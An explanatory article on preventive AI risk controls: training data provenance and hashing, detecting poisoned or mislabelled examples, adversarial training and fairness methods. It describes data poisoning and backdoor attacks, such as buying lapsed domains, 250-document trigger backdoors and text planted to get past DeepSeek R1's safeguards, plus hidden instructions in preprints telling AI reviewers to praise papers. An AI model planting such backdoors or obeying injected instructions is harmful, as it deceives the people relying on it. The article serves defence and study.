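# Training data verification, adversarial training and fairness-aware algorithms as preventive controls for AI risk

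## What preventive controls are and which failures these three address

A preventive control for AI risk is a measure that a developer applies before releasing a system to prevent a particular failure. Three common ones are training data verification, adversarial training and fairness-aware algorithms. Training data verification means checking where training data came from, whether anyone altered it and what it contains. Adversarial training means attacking a model during training so that it learns to withstand the attacks. Fairness-aware algorithms are learning methods that include a measure of equality between groups of people.

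Auditors and security engineers distinguish between preventive, detective and corrective controls, and a bank that uses a model to decide on loans will probably want all three. As a preventive control, the bank checks the repayment records the model will learn from before launch and discards a faulty batch. A detective control comes into play some months after launch, when an analyst notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. The bank then takes corrective steps by switching the model off, reviewing the refused applications and compensating the people it wronged.

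Whether a control counts as preventive depends on which failure it is meant to address. Checking a bank's training records detects bad records, but it is a preventive control against wrongful refusals because it happens before any applicant is refused. Prevention spares applicants that harm, but the bank has to guess in advance what might go wrong. Detecting a failure afterwards only requires an analyst to notice it.

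### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple loan model may have a dozen, while a large language model has billions. Training sets these numbers using examples.

Suppose a loan model has a single input $x$, the applicant's debt as a share of yearly income. The model computes $z = wx + b$ and converts it to a probability of default, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its parameters, $w$ and $b$, start at 1 and −2. The first example is a past customer with $x = 0.6$. The model gives this customer a 20% chance of default, but according to the bank's records the customer defaulted. The *loss* measures how wrong the model was. Here it is $-\ln p$, about 1.62, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of the default.

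Calculus then gives the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\text{new parameter} = \text{old parameter} - \eta \times \text{gradient}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.5$, $w$ rises to 1.24 and $b$ to −1.60, and the model now gives the same customer a 30% chance of default. Training consists of a great many such steps over a great many examples.

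This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the record is true. If the customer repaid but a clerk typed the wrong code, the step is the same size and the model gets worse.

Language models learn by the same kind of step. The input is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. Developers usually begin with *pretraining*, a long first training on a very large amount of text, and follow it with *fine-tuning*, a shorter training that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. Fine-tuning often uses pairs of instructions and good answers. Tuning on instructions takes relatively few examples, so an attacker needs to tamper with fewer of them, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, a catalogue for general-purpose AI.

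### Bad data, crafted inputs and unequal errors

Training data verification addresses faults that a model learns from its data. Suppose the bank merges records from two branches. One branch writes "1" for a loan that the customer repaid, the other writes "1" for a default, and nobody has documented the difference. After the merger, every customer of the first branch who repaid is labelled a defaulter, and training pushes the model towards refusing people like them. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Gipiškis and colleagues list missing documentation between organisations as a source of risk, and give an unannounced change in a dataset's format as an example.

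Someone may deliberately put examples into training data to change how the trained model behaves, which is called *data poisoning*. This can create a *backdoor*, behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, a poisoned loan model might assess most applications normally but always approve applicants who ask for exactly 7,777 euros. Ordinary testing will probably miss this because hardly anyone in the test data asks for that amount. Accurate data can also be dangerous, such as a text from which a language model could learn to help someone make a weapon. Developers do most data verification before training starts, though they can also watch for odd examples during training.

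Adversarial training addresses a failure that can occur even when the training data is flawless. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output. Gipiškis and colleagues repeat the standard example of a stop sign with a specially designed sticker, which a self-driving car's model may classify as a sign to accelerate. An attacker can find such alterations with the same calculus that training uses to lower the loss, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the *input* to raise it. Keeping the model secret is only a partial defence, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others with a different design and different training data.

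Crafted inputs can also be plain words. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 17 preprints from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to give only positive reviews.

In adversarial training, the developer creates inputs designed to cause errors and trains the model to answer them correctly, either from the start or in a later round on a finished model. This is meant to protect against attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data a model receives in use. For example, a model that recognizes stop signs altered with stickers may still fail to recognize one with snow on it, which is a natural cause of error.

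Fairness-aware algorithms address a failure that is harder to see, because a model can have a higher error rate for one group than another and still do well on average. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past customers from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, and 900 in each group repaid. The model catches 70 of the 100 defaulters in each group, but it also wrongly flags 90 of the customers who repaid in group A and 270 in group B. The *false positive rate*, here the share of customers who repaid but were flagged, is 10% for group A and 30% for group B. If group B makes up a tenth of the bank's customers, the model is right about 86% of the time overall, which may look acceptable to anyone who doesn't check each group separately.

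Training can produce this result even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Gradient steps lower the average loss over all records, and a group that supplies a tenth of the records has a correspondingly small effect on that average. Records of past decisions may also reflect the prejudice of the people who made them, which the model then learns too. A fairness-aware method can give some records more weight before training, add a penalty for inequality to the loss during training, or adjust the cut-off for refusal afterwards. The developer also has to choose which inequality to reduce, because there are several definitions of fairness and they can conflict.

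### Where the measures appear in frameworks and law

The broadest list of proposed measures is in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025), which extracts 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorts all but 16 of them into 23 subcategories. Checking and filtering data falls under "Data Governance", which has 57 mitigations from seven of the documents. Adversarial training is one example under "Model Safety Engineering", which has 38 mitigations, also from seven documents.

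Fairness has no subcategory of its own. The closest is perhaps "Societal Impact Assessment", with 28 mitigations, but that covers studying a system's effects on society, and a learning algorithm does not fit well there. One likely reason fairness lacks a subcategory is that the chosen documents deal mainly with the most capable general-purpose models, whereas much of the worry about unequal treatment concerns narrower systems that score people for loans or jobs. Saeri and colleagues also note that how often a measure appears in such documents need not match how much it matters or how widely developers have adopted it.

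Fairness has a firmer basis in European law. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include models for credit assessment, and two of its articles relate to the three measures.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for, among other things, the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find. Article 10 therefore covers data verification and much of fairness, at least where unfairness comes from the data. The Commission's summary refers to datasets free of errors, but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

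To look for bias against a group, a developer often needs to know who belongs to it, and privacy law may protect that information. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page addresses this by exceptionally allowing providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, to the extent strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. That wording includes preventive, detective and corrective controls. It does not require adversarial training, so a developer could try to comply by other means.

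None of this binds the bank yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

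### What organisations do after an incident

News reports of what happens after an AI system fails give a rather different picture from frameworks and laws, which describe what developers ought to do. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries, each with one news article, from three public databases of AI incidents and used a language model to extract the actions anyone took in response. They could classify 6,893 of the entries, using MIT's taxonomy plus nine subcategories they added for responses it did not list separately. Depending on the database, between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries contain at least one of the added subcategories.

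That makes the gap look bigger than it is, because some of the new types only subdivide what MIT's list already contains. One of these is investigating an incident, which appears in 30.1% to 42.8% of entries. Action by courts, police and regulators, which appears in 33.5% to 44.6%, is a more genuine addition.

A typical case is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after his journey, contrary to the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, and the airline said it would update the chatbot. The payment is a corrective control. The update, if it happened, was also a corrective response to this customer's case, but it was preventive for later customers.

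These figures do not show that organisations neglect prevention, because the language model's instructions excluded measures that preceded an incident, and journalists seldom hear when a company cleans a dataset or retrains a model. The study also records responses as the press reported them, including mere promises, and does not measure whether they worked.

In the MIT taxonomy, Saeri and colleagues did not assess how effective the measures are, what they cost or how they interact. A developer deciding whether to use a preventive control needs to know what it stops and how good the evidence for that is. The developer also needs to know how much money and computing time the control takes, and how much useful data or accuracy is lost by using it. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that filtering bad material out of very large collections of web text can mean losing a significant amount of data.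 Finally, the developer needs to know which cases the control misses, either because they are too subtle for it to detect or because it was never designed to catch them.

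## Recording where training data came from and checking that it is unchanged

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what anyone has done to it since. With good records, a developer can trace each document in the training data back to its source and confirm that nobody has altered it along the way. The records are much less useful for judging whether the document was harmless to begin with.

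### From a web page to a training run

A web page with a recipe and readers' comments, for example, passes through six stages on its way into a language model. The developer can record or check something at each stage.

The developer first records the web address, publisher and licence of each source. For data bought from a supplier, the developer instead keeps a custody record of who has handled it. Next, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves them) downloads the page, and the developer records the time and keeps the exact file received. Extraction software then removes menus and layout, leaving plain text. Recording the software's name and version is useful because another program may drop comments that this one keeps.

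During cleaning, filters remove duplicates, text in other languages and poor writing. If the developer logs what each filter did, investigators can later work out how a bad document got through. In storage, the developer can restrict who can change the files, log every access and check periodically that they haven't changed. During the training run, the developer can record which documents the model was trained on at each step.

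Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose most of these measures for the most advanced AI systems. They also recommend write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite, and approval by more than one person before anyone changes a dataset. They would record which model wrote any AI-generated text. A model can pick up another model's traits from text the other model wrote, even when the text is unrelated to those traits, at least if both derive from the same base model.

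People who reuse a dataset also need documentation that explains what is in it. A single page stating what each code means would have prevented the mix-up between the two bank branches.

### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool for checking that a file is unchanged is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

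A bank can hash its repayment records on the day it approves them, store the 64-character hash somewhere safe, and hash the file again just before training. If anyone has changed a digit in one record, the two hashes will differ, though they won't show which digit changed.

A hash offers little protection if it is stored next to the file, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. With a *digital signature*, the supplier of the data uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file, although a supplier can still sign bad data.

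### When the content behind an address changes

Many large image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, because storing and distributing the images themselves would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the images can change in the meantime, because domain registrations often lapse and a new owner can put anything at the old addresses.

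Researchers studied ten datasets distributed as lists of image links and found that someone could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in each by buying lapsed domains, for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is around 40,000 images. To find out whether people were still downloading these datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

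They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. They looked for signs of a real attack of this kind in two of the datasets and found none.

The maintainer can defend against this by publishing a hash of every image along with its address. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers built a check into the most popular download program. Hashes help only if the download program checks them. Two older datasets of faces already came with hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes.

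Hash checks also reject harmless changes. If a website resizes a photo or saves it in a different format, the picture looks the same but its hash is different. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, though probably almost none of them were malicious.

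A *perceptual hash*, which gives similar values for images that look alike, would save most of these. But an attacker can make a harmful change to an image without changing its perceptual hash, so the hash isn't much use against deliberate poisoning.

Wikipedia has a related problem. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot can preserve vandalism that volunteers removed from the live site minutes later. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, leaving aside obstacles such as bans and limits on the number of edits. Checking hashes would not reveal these edits, because the vandalised snapshot is the official one. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. This would catch about 90% of the bad edits that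 editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. The archive has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

### Matching images against lists of known abuse material

Hashes can also identify files that should not be in a dataset. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. A developer can hash every image in a dataset and look for matches on these lists without anyone viewing the images. Nobody can turn the hashes back into pictures.

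The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.8 billion captioned images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) found 1,008 links in it to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The non-profit behind the dataset had filtered it for such material before release but missed these links. It withdrew the dataset the day the paper was published and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later.

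For the clean-up, LAION compared hashes of its images with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, one British and one Canadian, and some more from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It had computed its own hashes in 2023 in response to the work on poisoning by Carlini and colleagues. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other links probably no longer worked.

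LAION also removed images that a classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. The whole clean-up removed about 65 million image-caption pairs, or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version, without most sexual content, omits 176 million, or 3%. Anyone who still has the old list can delete whatever is missing from the new one, but because millions of links were removed, they cannot tell which few were illegal.

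This method finds only material that someone has already reported. The lists went up to July 2024, and they would not match a new image or an old one saved in a different format.

Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* names the image generator Stable Diffusion as one such model. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible, and the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Old copies of the dataset are also hard to remove. After the cleaned version came out, yjernite, a Hugging Face employee, flagged a copy on the platform that appeared to be the original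 (*Legal issue(s)*).

### Authentic records of malicious text

The main limit of these checks is that an authentic record can contain malicious content. For example, someone might post a false claim in the comments under an online recipe. The crawler saves the page accurately, the developer hashes it, and every later check confirms that the saved page, including the false claim, has not changed.

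Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. They multiplied three proportions:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The researchers scanned 181,857 web pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text and ran an extraction program, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the pages. Only slightly more of the pages with their original comments passed (7.2%), so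 the filters hardly distinguish between planted and ordinary comments.

An attempt on a randomly chosen page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success. This is low but not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Other researchers have found that 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor, so Graf and colleagues think an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting makes feasible.

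I would treat the estimate as rough, though.

 The researchers never posted anything on real websites, some sites probably block automated comments, and another developer's filters might let through more or less.

Advertisements also let outsiders place text on many pages, but they turned out not to work because their content loads separately and doesn't appear in the extracted plain text.

Poisoned text that gets into the training data also does not always have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that included claims favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the rates were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one.

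Banerjee and Aarne report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. This gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Even a perfect provenance record would have listed the right repositories and files without showing that the text had been planted.

More detailed provenance records would help somewhat. If the extraction program marked which parts of a page came from commenters, a developer could drop those parts or filter them more strictly, as Graf and colleagues suggest. A person or program also has to examine the content itself, which Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing. They propose filters for poisoned text, methods for finding messages hidden in innocent-looking data, and ways to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

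They consider all of this underdeveloped, and they use a calculation to show why filters alone may not be enough. Suppose a model learns from 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 287,000 poisoned tokens to get through must plant 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of the data. Filters that catch more poisoned text also tend to discard more good text.

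### Showing an outsider what a model learned from

This section has so far assumed that the developer is honest, but a dishonest one could give a regulator or customer a false list of training data. Repeating the whole training run to check the list would be far too expensive to do routinely.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof of training data, which takes less computation. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The verifier then makes three kinds of check.

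One method ties the order of the training data to its contents. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a single number, which determines both the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the documents. If the developer later swaps even one document in the declared dataset, the number changes and produces a completely different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints saved during training.

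Another uses the fact that models briefly do better on text they have just seen. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the verifier computes

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

This should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. If the developer made up the checkpoints or skipped much of the data, the jump is missing. Testing 1% of the documents is enough, and together these two checks use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training.

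The verifier can also retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. This check is the most reliable but takes the most compute, so it is only practical for a few suspicious stretches of training.

Undeclared data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier cannot test for documents that the developer never handed over. Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to the data for one stretch of a small model's training. The memory test did not detect the addition, but the parameters had moved unusually far in that stretch, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. Smaller additions can escape detection, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training and cannot be hashed in advance.

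*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that handles undeclared data better. It writes a signed entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after the step. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The software replays a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change in the parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

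In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always caught added data at the amounts that matter for poisoning, but they had spread the additions evenly over the training run. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a change spread over 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of escaping ($0.99^{500}$), while one confined to 10 steps escapes about 90% of the time. More replays would help but would take more computation. They tested no model larger than 2 billion parameters, and their fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own machines.

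Choi and colleagues' method requires developers to hand over their data, code and parameters, which many companies would refuse to do. *Zero-knowledge proofs* could avoid this disclosure because they let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about the data without seeing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) is designed to prove that a model was trained on a dataset that an authority has approved, which might suit a hospital with confidential patient records.

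According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running is more efficient, but attackers can sometimes get around its protections. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that cryptographic methods also need exact matches. If an author asks whether a model learned from a certain article, comparing hashes will miss a copy with one word changed.

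### What the records cost

Computing hashes takes little computation, but keeping full records of training takes a lot of storage. Banerjee and Aarne would like a snapshot of every training step, but say this would probably cause major storage problems. Choi and colleagues trained a small model with 124 million parameters, which take up about half a gigabyte. Saving the parameters at all 18,000 steps would take roughly 9 terabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for the 18 checkpoints they used. The largest models have thousands of times as many parameters.

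These measures also take up staff time, because engineers have to wait for approvals and maintain logs. Banerjee and Aarne think this is one reason companies don't adopt them. Some precautions can make the data worse. For example, splitting the work on filters between teams, so that no insider knows the whole system, may lead to poorer filters.

How much data a developer loses depends largely on when they start checking it. A developer who saves and hashes each image at the first download can keep using that copy even if the website later resizes the original. One who starts from an old list of addresses may lose more than half of the images still online, as with the images from 2018. But keeping copies brings back the storage costs and legal problems that led maintainers to publish lists of addresses instead of the images.

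Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify the technical details of such record-keeping. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance, because they doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to invest enough.

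## Detecting poisoned and mislabelled training examples

Malicious content in authentic documents is difficult to find because an attack may need only a few hundred documents, and the attacker can write them to look ordinary. Honest labelling mistakes are a separate problem and are often easier to find.

### How a few examples can plant a backdoor

The bank's loan model shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose it gets a second input $t$, which is 1 if the applicant asks for exactly 7,777 euros and 0 otherwise. The model now computes $z = wx + ut + b$, and the new parameter $u$ starts at 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ is

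$$(p - y)\,t$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, and $y$ is 1 if the record lists the customer as a defaulter and 0 if it doesn't.

For a customer who asked for any other amount, $t$ and the gradient are both 0, so these records don't change $u$. Suppose an applicant who asks for 7,777 euros has an 80% predicted chance of default, and an attacker adds false records in which customers with the same debts asked for that amount and repaid. With the same step size as before (0.5), one false record lowers $u$ by 0.4, which cuts the applicant's predicted risk to 73%. After ten false records it is 25%, even if $w$ and $b$ stay the same, and the bank would probably approve the loan. The false records don't change $u$'s effect on people who ask for other amounts, because it is always zero.

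Clean examples can interfere with a backdoor to some extent, because a large neural network has no parameter reserved for the trigger, but they do little to correct the backdoor if the trigger rarely appears in clean data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photos in ten classes. With many of the marks they tried, the trained model put about 90% or more of marked test images in the attacker's chosen class. It classified 92–93% of unmarked images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data.

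### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier research on language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three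 times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be observed only after the model has learned to refuse them.

The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers compared the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

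With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

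The researchers also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The poison was somewhat less effective when much of it fell into the same *batch*, the group of examples used for a single gradient step. The researchers suspect that a model needs several steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

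Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They found the same when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The Llama models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

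Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but it still worked some of the time after at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. It is less clear whether safety training removes backdoors.

Some attacks may need more than 250 documents. The largest model in the experiment is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

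### What detection costs when poison is rare

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the *base rate* of poison, which is the share of documents that are poisoned. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are about as long, 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in 620,000.

Suppose a detector has a *recall* of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of the poisoned documents, and a false positive rate of 1%. The developer deletes everything it flags:

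| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | about 237 | about 1.5 million |
| Kept | about 13 | about 153 million |

Only one in about 6,500 deleted documents is poisoned. One person working full-time, at a minute per document, would need about 13 years to check them all and recover the clean ones. The developer will probably accept the loss, since 1% of the data isn't much, unless the detector tends to flag a particular kind of useful text.

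The 13 remaining poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. A recall of 60% would have been enough to reduce 250 to 100. But the detector has to recognise the kind of poison the attacker used, and a recall of 95% on known examples could fall close to zero on an unfamiliar attack. As in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, an attacker can also make up for the filter by planting more documents, here about 5,000 to leave 250 in the data.

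*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for poisoned pairs of images and text. It looks for repeated phrases and for captions that don't resemble those of similar images, then removes examples that rank as suspicious on several such measures. Li, Xiao and colleagues report an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4% over 19 attack set-ups. In 13 of the 19, the attack's success rate was at most 1% on models trained on the filtered data.

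At that false positive rate, a developer with 155 million clean examples would lose about 8.4 million of them. Li and colleagues also found that the method removed examples from unpoisoned datasets and sometimes failed against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Screening the text

One of the simplest detectors is a word-frequency screen, which counts how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flags examples containing words that are far more common in the suspect data. Another option is to use a language model to classify every example as suspicious or not.

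In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word screen and a language model on a public dataset with a crude backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick". Both caught every poisoned example. The word screen flagged no clean examples, and the language model flagged 6% of them. On another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, the word screen caught none of the poisoned examples, while a language model given information about the attack caught them all.

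Developers can also use perplexity to detect poison, by running a trusted language model over the training text and flagging passages to which the model assigns very low probability. This should work well on gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' experiment. However, they warn that such screening can produce many false positives, because real data is full of anomalies. Computer code, lists of part numbers and badly scanned books, for instance, may look as odd as a trigger.

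Poison written in normal language is harder to catch this way. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) poisoned a Hindi text classifier using either a rare but real word or a natural sentence as the trigger. Their defence, which compares perplexity across several language models, lowered the average success rate of the two attacks by 46.4% and 44.1%, so many of the attacks still succeeded.

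Results on fine-tuning data from outside contributors can be even worse. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested existing filters on poisoned examples that looked like ordinary contributions. Most of the poisoned examples went undetected, and the best filter had an F1 score of 0.378 out of a possible 1. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned.

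### Patterns inside a trained model

Some detectors train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it processes each example. A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its *representation* of the input. Images of marked planes labelled as birds may look like any other planes in the raw pixels, but the model has learned to treat the mark as strong evidence for "bird", so the representations of these images can differ from those of real birds.

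*Activation clustering* uses this difference. The developer collects the representations of all the examples with one label, reduces each one to a few numbers, and uses a standard algorithm to divide them into two groups. With clean data, the two groups are usually similar in size and not very distinct. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious, and the developer can inspect it, remove it or correct its labels. But a clean class can also split, for example because some of the birds are flying and others are on the ground.

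Tran and colleagues' *spectral signatures* give every example a score instead. For each label, the developer takes these steps:

1. Compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every training example $x_i$ with that label.
2. Subtract their average $\bar{R}$, so that the representations are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector.
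4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

After doing this for every label, the developer trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose nine clean images lie at 0 along $v$ and one poisoned image lies at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the poisoned one scores $(10-1)^2 = 81$.

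In Tran and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method often removed every poisoned image. In one of the worst cases, it left 57 of 250, but that was too few for the backdoor to work. The retrained model misclassified 2% of the marked images, compared with 74.2% before retraining and 1.2% for a model trained only on clean images. Accuracy on normal images stayed about the same. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

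The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples beforehand, because the method removes one and a half times that number from each label. If the guess is 500 and there are ten labels, the method discards 7,500 of about 50,000 images, even if only one label contains poison. It also requires training the model twice, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

Very rare poison is a further difficulty. The researchers prove that the method can separate the two groups if their average representations are far enough apart:

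$$\text{distance}^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The distance must be about $11\sigma$ if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and over $1{,}900\sigma$ if one document in 620,000 is poisoned. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without that guarantee. Pretraining text also has no labels to group the documents by.

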